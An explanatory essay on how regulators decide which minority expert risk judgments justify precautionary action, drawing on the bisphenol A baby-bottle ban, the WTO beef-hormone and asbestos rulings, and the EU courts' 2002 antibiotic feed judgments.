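# How Regulators Decide Which Experts' Risk Judgments Trigger Precautionary Action

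## The problem of choosing among experts who disagree

Regulators of chemicals, crops and laboratories rely on scientific experts to judge how dangerous something is. When the experts disagree, regulators must decide whose judgment is enough to justify a restriction, often years before more research could settle the matter. Precautionary rules, under which governments should not wait for proof before acting, entered German air pollution law in the 1970s and have since spread to environmental and health law in much of the world. Regulators now have to choose among experts more often because of these rules, which contain little guidance on how to choose.

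### The baby bottle decision of 2011

In 2010 the European Commission had to decide what to do about baby bottles made of polycarbonate. This hard plastic can release small amounts of the chemical bisphenol A when heated. Denmark had temporarily banned the chemical in food-contact plastics for children up to age three, and France suspended bottles containing it a few months later. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), whose scientific panels advise the EU on food risks, whether Denmark had good grounds for its ban.

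EFSA's 21-member panel spent six months reviewing hundreds of studies and kept the existing limit for bisphenol A, according to FoodNavigator's *EFSA rejects bisphenol A concerns, reconfirms TDI* (2010). The limit is a "tolerable daily intake", an estimate of how much a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. It was based on a study in which rats showed no adverse effect at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing that dose by a safety factor of 100 gave a limit of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, and even the most exposed infants consumed less than that.

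One member dissented. According to EFSA's summary, this scientist agreed that the newer studies could not support a lower limit, but thought they left open the possibility of harm at doses below the one used to set the existing limit. The scientist therefore wanted EFSA to call the limit temporary. The studies reported changes in brain chemistry, immune effects and greater susceptibility to breast cancer in animals exposed early in life. The majority thought the studies had too many shortcomings for anyone to say yet what the findings meant for people.

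The Danish scientists had relied mainly on a different experiment, in which rats swam through a maze. They found no clear evidence of harm in it, but were uncertain about learning ability in some rats at low doses. The experimenters had taken out any rat still swimming after three minutes and recorded it as if it had escaped at that moment, so any errors it might have made later were not counted. When EFSA's statisticians re-analysed the data to allow for this, they found very high variation, and the panel called the experiment inconclusive on learning and memory. Neither group thought the experiment proved harm, but the Danes treated the unclear result as a reason for caution, while the panel saw it as a reason to leave the limit alone.

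Four months later, *Commission Directive 2011/8/EU* (2011) banned the bottles in the EU. The preamble mentions the minority opinion, but it also gives several other reasons. Young infants eliminate the chemical less well than adults, and the bottles were their main source of it. Glass and other plastics were already on sale. Manufacturers had begun to switch voluntarily, so the economic impact would be small. The ban is therefore weak evidence that one dissenter in 21 can move a regulator alone. This dissenter had help from two national governments, the majority admitted a gap in its knowledge, and the remedy was cheap.

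EFSA adopted a temporary limit for bisphenol A in 2015, and the Commission banned the substance in food-contact materials generally in December 2024, as EFSA's *Bisphenol A and other bisphenols* records. The officials who had to decide in 2011 had neither decision to rely on.

### Assessing a risk and managing it

A *risk judgment* is an expert's statement, in words or numbers, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A *minority estimate* is a risk judgment that fewer than half of the experts consulted hold, or that the official committee rejects. The *trigger* is the finding, vote or opinion that allows or obliges a regulator to take a precautionary measure. Denmark's trigger was an assessment by its own National Food Institute. The Commission's trigger was a broader finding that the science remained uncertain, based partly on the minority estimate.

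Regulators also separate *risk assessment*, estimating how large a risk is, from *risk management*, deciding what to do about it. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 National Academy of Sciences study requested by the US Congress, is the classic statement of this distinction. Assessors ask whether a substance causes a harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and what overall risk follows. Managers then weigh the options in light of engineering, economic, social and political concerns. EU food law defines assessment in four similar steps and describes management as a process "distinct from risk assessment".

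A risk manager may accept a scientific assessment and still take precautions it does not call for, as Canada's health minister, Tony Clement, did with bisphenol A. In 2008 he announced plans for a ban while conceding that, according to the government's own science, newborns and infants were exposed to less than the levels that cause effects. *Outside Looking In*, an article on science in regulation, quotes him as saying, "It is better to be safe than sorry."

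Disagreement among experts makes the separation harder to keep. The National Academy of Sciences committee pointed out that assessors constantly have to fill gaps in the evidence by inference, and that choosing one inference over another can involve policy as well as science. The safety factor of 100 for bisphenol A is one such inference. So is the decision to call a limit "temporary", which does not change the number but encourages a manager to act. A regulator who picks one expert's assessment over another's may be making a policy choice while appearing only to follow the science.

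### The precautionary principle and its three parts

The precautionary principle is the rule that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm does not by itself justify inaction. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states able to take "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" shall not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing them.

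Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, break such rules into a damage condition (how bad the threatened harm must be), an epistemic condition (what one must know or have reason to believe) and a remedy, which follows when both conditions are met. Most official formulas have the same three parts. The table compares the Rio wording with four others: two that Bourguignon (2015) collected for the European Parliament in *The precautionary principle*; one from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, reprinted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*; and Article 7 of the EU's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002).

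| Formula | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea ministers, 1990 | Possible damage from persistent, toxic substances that build up in living things | No proof of a causal link needed | Act to avoid the damage |
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Full certainty lacking | Do not postpone cost-effective measures on that ground |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Threats to health or the environment | Some causal links not fully established | Take precautions; the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof |
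| EU food law, 2002 | Possible harmful effects on health | Uncertainty remains after an assessment | Provisional, proportionate measures, with a later review |
| UNESCO ethics commission, 2005 | Morally unacceptable harm | Harm plausible but uncertain | Act to avoid or reduce the harm |

Formulations of the precautionary principle differ widely in how much uncertainty they tolerate. Bourguignon places several on a scale of probability. Rio is near the top, where harm is close to proven, and the North Sea declaration is near the bottom, where evidence is only beginning to accumulate. The Swedish and French environmental laws fall in between. Certainty and uncertainty are states of somebody's mind, but the drafters did not specify whose judgment counts.

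That omission leaves a wide range of readings. The condition could require the official committee to admit uncertainty, in which case a lone dissenter would make no difference, or it could require only one qualified scientist's doubt, in which case almost every product would meet it. In *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, the policy analyst René von Schomberg (2006) leans some way towards the wider reading by counting continuing scientific controversy as a form of scientific uncertainty. But he adds that all scientific advice carries some uncertainty, and that this alone is not a reason to invoke the principle. So regulators still need a way to tell which controversies matter.

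Carter and Peterson distinguish the strength of a claimed link between an activity and a harm from the strength of the grounds for believing in that link. This distinction helps identify what experts disagree about. Someone may be sure that one project has a modest chance of wiping out a salmon population, but have only weak grounds for thinking that another has a high chance of doing so. It is not obvious which project to restrict. The bisphenol A panel split over the grounds. Its members agreed on the number but disagreed about how confident to be in it, and reporting only the number would hide that disagreement.

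It seems sensible to require less evidence when the threatened harm is worse, but people disagree about how bad a harm is. The loss of a salmon species is grave to an environmental agency and may be minor to a construction company. If a harm counts as severe whenever anyone rates it so, the evidence required falls to almost nothing in every case. A fixed standard avoids that problem, but it requires as much evidence for a possible catastrophe as for a nuisance. The regulator therefore has to choose whose view of the harm counts as well as whose view of the evidence.

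An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how much a decision can depend on which experts officials listen to. A lake seems to be dying. Officials can add iron acetate, which will do some harm to land animals that drink the water, or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions about what would happen. If the death of the lake is valued at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, the outcomes are as follows.

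| | Opinion A: iron saves the lake | Opinion B: the lake recovers anyway | Opinion C: the lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

One cautious rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means doing nothing, since its worst outcome is −12 and that of adding iron is −17. Another, *minimax regret*, is to work out how far each option could fall short of the best available choice if a given opinion turned out to be true, then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding iron falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so under this rule the choice is to add iron.

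If the officials decide that the holders of opinion C are not credible and strike out that column, the best choice under maximin becomes adding iron. If they strike out opinion A instead, doing nothing is best under both rules. Neither rule uses probabilities or the number of experts who hold each opinion, so an opinion held by one expert has as much influence as an opinion held by a thousand. Under rules like these, the officials' task is almost entirely to decide which opinions to admit.

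### Minorities that warn and minorities that reassure

The bisphenol A dissenter saw a possible danger where colleagues saw no reason to change course. Sometimes the minority instead denies a danger that most experts accept is real. Von Schomberg says that before the precautionary principle, politicians could use persistent dissent among scientists as a reason, or an excuse, for doing nothing.

Under the Rio wording of the precautionary principle, regulators should not delay action because a minority of experts doubts the risk, since those doubts show only that certainty is incomplete. The wording gives much less support to a minority that warns of a risk, because it rules out one reason for inaction but does not require action whenever someone is worried. The Wingspread wording goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on the activity.

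Treating the two minorities differently is open to an objection that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Harris and Søren Holm. If people systematically give more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety, they form a distorted picture of the world, and the distortion may eventually do more damage than it prevents. Defenders answer that regulators, unlike researchers, aim to avoid harm and may therefore use different standards of evidence. This answer is more convincing for risk management than for risk assessment. An assessor can report warning and reassuring opinions with equal care, and a manager can then decide that missing a real danger would be the worse mistake. The European Parliament took a step in that direction in December 2000 when, as Bourguignon notes, it asked for risk assessments to include minority scientific opinions.

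The labels also depend on the action under discussion. When the proposed remedy has its own dangers, both sides can claim to be the cautious one. In the lake example, opinion A is a warning about doing nothing, and opinion C is a warning about adding iron.

### Four fields and five questions

Regulators have faced such disputes in many areas. Four of them supply most of the useful precedents.

In chemical regulation, where agencies set exposure limits and can ban particular uses, much of the conflict is between official bodies. Authorities have published tolerable intakes for bisphenol A that differ by a factor of 250,000, according to *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*. The European Medicines Agency has formally recorded its disagreement with the European Food Safety Authority about the chemical.

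No one may release or sell genetically modified organisms in the EU without authorisation. Von Schomberg explains that EU rules treat them as potentially hazardous from the start, so the applicant must demonstrate safety case by case. The disputes arose when national governments, citing their own scientists, banned crops that the EU had authorised on the advice of its central panel.

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn how natural strains could change in the same ways. In the United States, the federal agencies that fund this work have also been largely responsible for controlling it. Virologists and their critics disagree about how likely a laboratory accident is to start a pandemic, and many of the people who know the experiments best depend on them for their careers.

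Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere or fertilising the ocean with iron. No single agency is in charge of it, and governments have mostly acted through environmental treaties. Scientists have not agreed on how large the risks are, or even on whether it is wise to measure them with outdoor experiments.

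In each field, a regulator choosing among experts has to answer five questions, and all five were already present in the bisphenol A case.

1. Who is the expert? EFSA selects panel members for scientific excellence and independence, so the dissenter had passed the same selection as the other 20. The Danish scientists had standing of another kind, as their government's official advisers.
2. What stands behind the judgment? The warnings rested on animal studies with acknowledged flaws and on a maze experiment that two competent groups read differently.
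3. Which body may act on it? EFSA could only advise. Denmark and France could impose temporary national bans, and the Commission could make a ban binding on the whole EU.
4. Does the expert have a stake in the outcome? Money is the obvious kind, but a scientist may also have a research programme or a public position to defend.
5. How should a regulator combine several judgments into one? The panel reported a majority conclusion with a dissent attached, which kept the dissent visible. An average would have buried it, and the danger is greater where experts answer in probabilities, as AI researchers do in surveys about human extinction.

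## When a minority opinion is credible enough to act on

When a warning comes from outside the official committee, officials have to ask whether its source is competent. That question did not arise with the dissent on bisphenol A, because the scientist sat on EFSA's own panel. One test comes from a 1998 ruling in a trade dispute over beef, in which the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) held that governments may act on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". The EU had hoped to justify a ban with such opinions but still lost the case, and the reasons it lost explain more about the test than the phrase does.

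### The ban on hormone-treated beef

Cattle farmers in North America use hormones to make their animals grow faster. The dispute concerned six hormones: oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone, which occur naturally in animals and people, and zeranol, trenbolone acetate and melengestrol acetate (MGA), which are synthetic. According to the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), European ministers first restricted hormones in farm animals in 1981, but left national rules on five of the six in place while officials studied their effects. They banned those five for growth promotion in 1985. The European Court of Justice annulled the law on procedural grounds in February 1988, and the ministers passed it again thirteen days later with the same content. The 1988 law also barred imports of meat from treated animals.

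The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996. A three-person panel hears a WTO dispute first, and either side can then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. Both bodies had to apply the SPS Agreement, a treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health. The treaty lets a country choose more protection than international standards provide, but requires it to base its measures on a risk assessment. The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets the international standards for food, relying on evaluations by JECFA, an expert committee run jointly by the UN's food and health agencies. JECFA had evaluated five of the hormones and considered them safe in beef if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

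The WTO panel made some effort to hear dissent. According to its 1997 report, it consulted scientists individually instead of setting up an expert review group, which would have had to agree on a common report. It told the scientists that it wanted to hear every view and was not seeking a consensus. Each side could nominate one expert, the panel picked three more from names that international bodies had put forward, and Codex sent another.

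Dissenters gained little from this because of how the panel then tested the ban. The panel checked whether the scientific conclusion implicit in the ban, that beef from treated cattle is unsafe, matched the conclusions of the studies the EU had submitted. Those studies had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly, so the ban failed. A matching test in effect favours mainstream science, because a minority view can pass only if somebody has already written it up as the conclusion of an assessment.

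The Appellate Body thought this too narrow. It said a measure needs only a "rational relationship" with the risk assessment, which may set out both mainstream and divergent opinions. The judges wrote that governments usually follow the mainstream, but that equally responsible governments may in good faith follow a divergent opinion from a qualified and respected source. They were most willing to accept this when the danger is life-threatening and appears clear and imminent. They added that disagreement among qualified scientists "who have investigated the particular issue at hand" can itself indicate uncertainty. The opinion most useful to the EU failed a similar requirement that the scientist have investigated the particular issue.

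### One cancer in a million women

Dr Lucier, one of the scientists advising the panel, gave that opinion at a meeting in February 1997. Lucier said that about 110,000 of every million women alive in the United States, Canada and Europe will get breast cancer, and that perhaps several thousand of those cancers are related to oestrogens from all sources outside the body, including eggs, meat, plants and fungi. Lucier estimated that one of the 110,000 would come from eating meat containing oestrogens used as prescribed to promote growth.

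In the passage the Appellate Body quotes, Lucier gives a single figure of one case per million women. The panel restated this as "a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million", adding the zero, and dismissed it as "not a scientifically identified risk".

The Appellate Body could not tell what the panel meant by a scientifically identified risk. It agreed that a government cannot base a ban solely on the fact that science can never prove a substance will not someday harm somebody. But if the panel was requiring a risk of some minimum size, the judges said, nothing in the treaty supported that requirement. In a footnote, they calculated that Lucier's figure could mean up to 371 people with cancer among the EU's 371 million inhabitants. This is roughly double what the estimate supports, because Lucier was speaking only of women and the judges multiplied by the whole population. A health minister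 might well want to prevent even the corrected number of cancers, somewhere under 200.

Lucier's estimate failed for lack of supporting research, not because the risk it described was too small to act on. He did not claim to have carried out or supervised studies of hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. The studies the EU itself had submitted did examine those residues, and they reached the opposite conclusion. The Appellate Body did not question Lucier's qualifications, but it held that a single divergent opinion could not reasonably overturn those studies.

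This reasoning is a little hard on Lucier. People who assess risks often work from other scientists' data, and the same ruling allows a government to rely on an assessment made by another country or an international organisation. It seems odd to require more personal involvement from the expert than from the government. A better reason for the result is that Lucier offered the figure as "my estimates" and the quoted passage doesn't show how he derived it, so a reader cannot tell how he got from several thousand cancers from all outside oestrogens to one from treated beef.

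The rest of the EU's evidence had a similar weakness. The EU relied heavily on 1987 monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, and on articles and opinions by individual scientists, seven of whom had come to the experts' meeting as members of its delegation. The Appellate Body accepted that this material was relevant and showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones, but found it not specific enough because none of it dealt with the traces that remain in beef. The EU had almost no evidence on MGA, partly because the United States and Canada had declined to hand over assessments they described as proprietary and confidential.

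The EU also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones and inspectors might not catch them. The panel had refused to consider this because it saw misuse as a matter of risk management. The Appellate Body replied that the term "risk management" does not appear in the treaty, and that an assessment may cover the risk in the real world "where people live and work and die". This could have helped the EU justify its ban, because both Lucier's estimate and the reassuring studies assumed proper use. But the EU had not assessed the danger of misuse. The closest document in the file was a conference paper with a theoretical framework for studying it.

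The ban therefore still had no risk assessment to support it. The European Commission welcomed the ruling anyway, pointing out that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions.

### The Commission's guidelines and the asbestos ruling

Two years later the European Commission wrote the test into its own policy. Under its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials should take "due account" of advice that only a minority of scientists supports, "provided the credibility and reputation of this fraction are recognised". A footnote refers to the hormones ruling.

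An earlier draft went further. Reuters, which had obtained it, reported at the launch that it would have allowed the views of a minority to justify action (Evans, 2000). Evans described the final wording as slightly diluted, but the change matters more than that for what counts as a trigger. A minority estimate could have triggered action under the draft, whereas the final text requires officials only to consider it and leaves the decision to them. Trade pressure may have contributed to the change, though Evans does not say so. The United States had imposed $117 million in sanctions over the beef ban and feared that the EU would use the precautionary principle to block other products.

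The guidelines also don't specify who decides whether a minority is credible. Leaving this to other scientists would give the majority a say in whether its critics are heard. The Commission, however, could find credible whichever minority supports a ban it already wants, and the guidelines warn against disguised protectionism. On the whole, they suggest that the Commission decides. They describe the decision to act as "eminently political" and note that where the institutions have broad discretion, the EU's courts look only for manifest errors, misuse of power and the like. When the guidelines were issued, the drug company Pfizer was already challenging a ban on one of its antibiotics, in a case that raised the question of how closely a court should examine the science.

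In WTO disputes the importing government makes the first judgment and a panel reviews it. *EC – Asbestos* (2001) gave governments more discretion in that first judgment. France had banned asbestos. Canada argued that people could work safely with chrysotile, the type at issue, under controlled conditions, and that when scientific evidence conflicts, a panel has to decide which side has the greater weight. The WTO's Appellate Body held instead that a government setting health policy need not automatically follow majority opinion, and that a panel need not decide the case by the preponderance of the evidence. This extended the 1998 test beyond food safety to the general rules on trade in goods. France won, though it barely needed to rely on this rule, because the judges regarded the danger of asbestos fibres as well known.

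Canada also complained that some of the panel's experts knew nothing about controlled use. The Appellate Body rejected this complaint because the panel had consulted five institutions and both sides before choosing the experts, Canada had not objected then, and the panel had told the experts to answer only questions within their own field. The panel could therefore assume that anyone who answered a question was competent to do so, which to some extent left the experts to judge their own competence.

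### New studies and a second hormones ruling

After 1998 the European Commission funded 17 studies of the hormones and their residues in beef to fill the gap that the Appellate Body had found, and its scientific committee on veterinary measures reviewed the results. In 1999 the committee concluded that oestradiol-17β can damage DNA and that nobody could set a safe threshold for it. For the other five hormones, it found signs of risk but too little information to complete an assessment. A 2003 EU law banned oestradiol-17β permanently and the other five provisionally. The United States and Canada kept their sanctions, and the EU challenged them.

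How much small doses of a hormone matter depends on whether it damages DNA. If it causes cancer only through its hormonal effects, a dose too small to have those effects should be harmless. If it also damages DNA directly, even the smallest dose may carry some risk, and traces in beef become a reasonable concern.

In the WTO dispute *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), a panel put 62 written questions to six scientists. It followed the majority on some points and, where the scientists were too divided, accepted whichever position it found most specific and best supported. The Appellate Body ruled that both methods were wrong, because the panel was deciding for itself what the best science was when its job was to review the EU's assessment.

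The judges said that a panel reviewing a measure should first identify its scientific basis, then verify that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source. The basis can be a minority view, but it must have the "necessary scientific and methodological rigour to be considered reputable science". Other scientists need not accept it as correct, so long as it is "legitimate science according to the standards of the relevant scientific community". Next, the panel should check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports the conclusions. Finally, it should decide whether those conclusions are enough to warrant the measure. The panel may ask experts for help at each stage, but it may not ask whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

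Dr Guttenplan, one of the six experts, thought the EU had done a thorough job of identifying possible harms. A study in mouse skin had found that a breakdown product of oestradiol caused mutations in living animals, and Guttenplan considered the evidence on this much stronger than before. The panel summarised some of this testimony, then ruled against the EU without explaining why the testimony did not count. The Appellate Body held that the panel had to give that explanation because the EU was entitled to rely on a minority view.

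But Guttenplan also thought the evidence that these harms occur was weak. When asked directly, Guttenplan and two other experts agreed that residues in treated beef carry no appreciable risk of cancer. All who answered said they could not guarantee zero risk, only that the risk was too small to calculate. The Appellate Body responded that it was not the panel's role to decide whether there was an appreciable risk. That follows from the kind of review it had described, but it has the awkward consequence that a ban could survive even if every expert at the hearing thought the danger negligible, provided that someone reputable had reasoned carefully to a different view.

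The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding against the oestradiol ban but considered the facts too contested to rule on the ban itself. No government won any of the three disputes because of a minority opinion. The EU lost in 1998 and got no ruling on oestradiol in 2008, and France had the stronger scientific evidence on asbestos. The law is clear enough that a government may act on a minority view, but these cases do not show what makes such a view sufficient.

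The 2008 ruling added a second way to use a minority view. The SPS Agreement allows provisional measures when the evidence is too thin for a proper risk assessment, provided the government seeks better information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The Appellate Body said that controversy among scientists does not prove the evidence is too thin, because an assessor can often reach a conclusion despite it. But if a qualified and respected scientist gives reasons to doubt that the existing evidence supports any firm conclusion about the risk, and those doubts prevent an objective assessment, a government may act provisionally on them. The scientist does not have to show that the product is dangerous, only that there is a gap in the case for its safety. The bisphenol A dissenter, who accepted the number but wanted EFSA to call it temporary, made roughly this kind of argument.

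### Two experts and their own committee

The Appellate Body also objected to the 2008 panel's use of two advisers, Dr Boisseau and Dr Boobis. Boisseau had belonged to JECFA from 1987 to 2002 and had taken part in its evaluations of all six hormones. Boobis had been a member from 1997 to 2006 and had taken part in four of them. When JECFA evaluated the three natural hormones in 1999, Boisseau chaired and Boobis was one of two rapporteurs. The EU's case was largely that JECFA had got these hormones wrong or had relied on outdated data.

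The panel had several reasons for choosing these experts. They had taken part in JECFA's work, which the panel needed to understand. JECFA decides by consensus, so its reports were not their personal work. Scientists also routinely review one another's findings, including findings that contradict their own. Finally, the panel had few alternatives. It identified only six available people with extensive expertise in risk analysis, and at least one side objected to each of them.

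The judges objected to the panel asking Boisseau and Boobis to evaluate an assessment that explicitly rejected their committee's conclusions, because people in that position naturally tend to defend their own approach. They did not doubt the two scientists' competence, and they expected experts to hold "very strong views" about their own subject. They also rejected the EU's complaints about Boobis's links with drug companies and about a statement Boisseau had made to the French Senate, because the EU had not connected either with the use of these hormones to promote growth.

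The transcript partly supported the judges. When the panel asked what evidence would demonstrate a danger, Boisseau said it would have to include data showing that JECFA's acceptable daily intakes were not cautious enough, so JECFA's critics would be judged against JECFA's own limits. When the United States asked whether there was enough information to assess five of the hormones, Boobis replied that JECFA had thought so. Boisseau also answered 59 of the 62 questions and Boobis 45, while no other expert answered more than 31.

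Overlap of this kind can also make agreement look broader than it is. In one filing, the Office of the US Trade Representative cited "clear agreement" among Boobis, Boisseau and JECFA about the steps that a safety evaluation should include. Boobis and Boisseau had each spent years on JECFA, so the three were not independent sources. The Appellate Body concluded that doubts about the two experts' impartiality were justifiable, and that the panel had denied the EU a fair hearing by consulting them.

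### Reputation and method

Any test that relies on respect gives insiders an advantage. Journal editors, appointment committees and international agencies largely decide which experts are respected, and most of them will hold the majority view. A dissenter therefore has to win recognition from people he or she thinks are mistaken. The Appellate Body described membership of JECFA as a sign of international recognition. By that measure, Boisseau and Boobis were highly qualified to judge whether JECFA had made a mistake, even though the panel should not have asked them that question. The bias does most harm when the established view is wrong, as official reassurances about mad cow disease in Britain were.

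A regulator can rely less on a scientist's reputation by examining the work itself. It can check whether the scientist studied the specific exposure or only the substance in general, and whether others can follow the steps from the data to the conclusion. Both WTO hormones rulings lean toward this approach. Lucier was qualified enough to advise a WTO panel, but his opinion failed because it lacked specific studies to support it. In 2008, the Appellate Body defined a respectable source largely by the rigour of its methods. Under these rulings, an unknown toxicologist's careful study of residues in beef should carry more weight than a famous toxicologist's opinion without such a study.

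This helps, but insiders still do the judging, because the standards for good method are those of "the relevant scientific community". They may judge more fairly, since a scientist can accept a colleague's method while rejecting the conclusions drawn from it. Money is a harder problem. The Commission had to pay for 17 studies to produce evidence about the particular risk in dispute, and a lone critic cannot do that. A critic also cannot check data that governments or companies keep confidential, as happened with MGA.

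Two teams may also use sound methods and still disagree. Dr Cogliano, another of the experts in the 2008 case, told the panel that nobody had demonstrated either side's claim about oestradiol. The EU claimed that it has no identifiable threshold, while the United States and Canada claimed that it has one, well above the levels in beef. Cogliano called these "different assumptions that each party uses in their interpretation of the available evidence". Both sides in such a case will pass a check on method, so the regulator still has to choose which assumption to act on.

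## What evidence must stand behind a warning

Where data are missing, scientists reason from assumptions, and a regulator may want to act on a more cautious assumption. Courts have had to decide how much support that assumption needs before acting on it counts as precaution rather than guesswork. The EU's Court of First Instance answered this in detail in September 2002, in two cases about antibiotics in animal feed. American judges had already faced the same problem over lead in petrol and benzene in factories.

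### The Danish warning about virginiamycin

For many years farmers added small doses of antibiotics to feed because treated animals reach slaughter weight sooner and on less food. From the 1970s many scientists warned that this could breed resistant bacteria in the animals. If the resistance then passed to people, drugs might stop working against dangerous infections. By 1998 the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended ending the practice, either immediately or gradually. Nobody had yet proved the link to resistance in humans, as the Court of First Instance (CFI) acknowledged in a press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

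Denmark banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer, from animal feed under a clause that let a member state temporarily suspend an additive the EU had authorised. According to *The Precautionary Principle*, Olivier Segnana's 2002 article on the two judgments, the Danish Veterinary Laboratory had warned that virginiamycin could make bacteria resistant to its whole class of antibiotics, the streptogramins, and that the resistance could move from animals to people. The laboratory conceded that there was no "acute threat to public health" because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but it was concerned that they might need them later.

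The European Commission put the question to its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN). On 10 July 1998 SCAN replied that virginiamycin posed no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark" and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It said nobody could make a full risk assessment without measuring how much resistance passes from livestock. SCAN and the Danish laboratory agreed about the immediate danger but disagreed about whether a possible, unmeasured future danger was a reason to act.

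Six days later Denmark presented an experiment on live rats, which offered new evidence that resistance could transfer. SCAN answered, without explaining why, that the study added nothing new. In December the Council, where national ministers meet, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed, and left four more on the market. It called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. Pfizer asked the court to annul the ban, as did Alpharma, which made bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. Both companies accused the Council of pursuing "zero risk" and of acting from political expediency, but they lost.

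### Uncertainty and conjecture

EU judges had previously required much less evidence. When drug companies challenged the beef hormone ban in *FEDESA*, the European Court of Justice looked only for manifest errors and abuses of power. Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, says the judges took the disagreement between governments as a sign that the evidence was inconclusive, then left the Council free to do as it pleased. Under that approach, a dispute among experts would almost be enough by itself to trigger precautionary action.

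Under the 2002 judgments, the Council did not need conclusive proof that the danger was real or serious, but it could not act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". Taken alone, this phrase is confusing, since a risk that scientists had verified would hardly call for precaution. The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002) is clearer. It requires the risk to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" when the authority acts.

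The court rejected zero risk as a goal because nobody can ever prove a product harmless, much the same reason the WTO's judges gave in 1998. It defined risk as involving some probability of harm and left the authorities to decide what level of risk society should not have to accept. In deciding, they may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it would be reversible and whether it might appear late.

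Pfizer mainly argued that patients would not suffer even if resistance did transfer. It said that Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, that streptogramin-resistant bacteria endangered only people with weak immune systems, and that new antibiotics could replace the old ones. The judges answered that the Council had to consider the whole Community, that scientists had observed resistance worldwide, and that resistance is "virtually irreversible". They added that doctors benefit from having several drugs to choose from and that it is proper to protect vulnerable patients. The Council had three studies on whether feed antibiotics led to resistance in people. They did not settle the question, but the court said the Council could act without waiting for conclusive studies.

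The judges asked whether the Council could, without manifest error, have reached its conclusion from the material it had. They did not decide whether the Danish scientists or SCAN had the stronger argument.

### Overruling the committee

SCAN had advised against the ban, so the court also had to decide when political authorities may overrule their own experts. It started from the fact that SCAN only gives advice. SCAN's members have no democratic mandate or political responsibility, and the court wrote that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

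The Council could disagree with the committee, but only with adequate reasons. An authority that departs from a committee's opinion must explain why by comparing its reasons with the committee's findings, and those reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate" with the opinion. It must examine the case carefully and impartially, including the reasoning that led the committee to its view. A minister who prefers to be safe but does not answer the committee's arguments has not met this standard.

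The Council met this requirement fairly easily because it relied largely on SCAN's own analysis and drew a different practical conclusion from it. A regulator that thinks the committee has misread the evidence has a harder task. It must produce an alternative reading of the same quality, and it will usually need other scientists to do so.

Expert advice must follow "the principles of excellence, independence and transparency", and authorities may act without the official committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances. The court applied these conditions strictly to the assessments of the rat study. SCAN's brief dismissal of the study did not count as a scientific opinion, because SCAN had not adopted it under its rules of procedure and had given no reasons. The discussion in the Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs did not count either, because that body was not an independent scientific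 committee and did not publish its analysis. The Council therefore had no valid scientific advice on the newest evidence.

The court upheld the ban anyway. It found exceptional circumstances, because the authorities already knew enough from SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's own comments to take account of the study. In Alpharma's case, SCAN had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc, and the Council did not wait for a scientific working group's report on antibiotic resistance, due in mid-1999. The court accepted that the Council could rely on SCAN's opinions about other antibiotics and on reports by national and international bodies, and could exclude from feed the products that doctors also used.

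*Antibiotics, the Precautionary Principle and the Court in First Instance*, a commentary on the two cases, criticises the court for applying its own requirements leniently. The criticism has some force, because the court excused the missing advice in both cases, which makes doing so look less like an exception. The bacitracin zinc case is more troubling because no committee had examined the product itself. But researchers had placed it in a class with the highest risk of transfer, and scientists ordinarily infer how a drug will behave from similar drugs.

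Paskalev defends the court by distinguishing valid reasoning from sound reasoning. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. On his reading, the judges checked whether the Council's conclusions followed from its evidence, without deciding whether the evidence was right, which they could do without scientific training. But a regulator that reasons carefully from bad studies would pass this check. Only the requirement of expert advice protects against that, and the court relaxed it.

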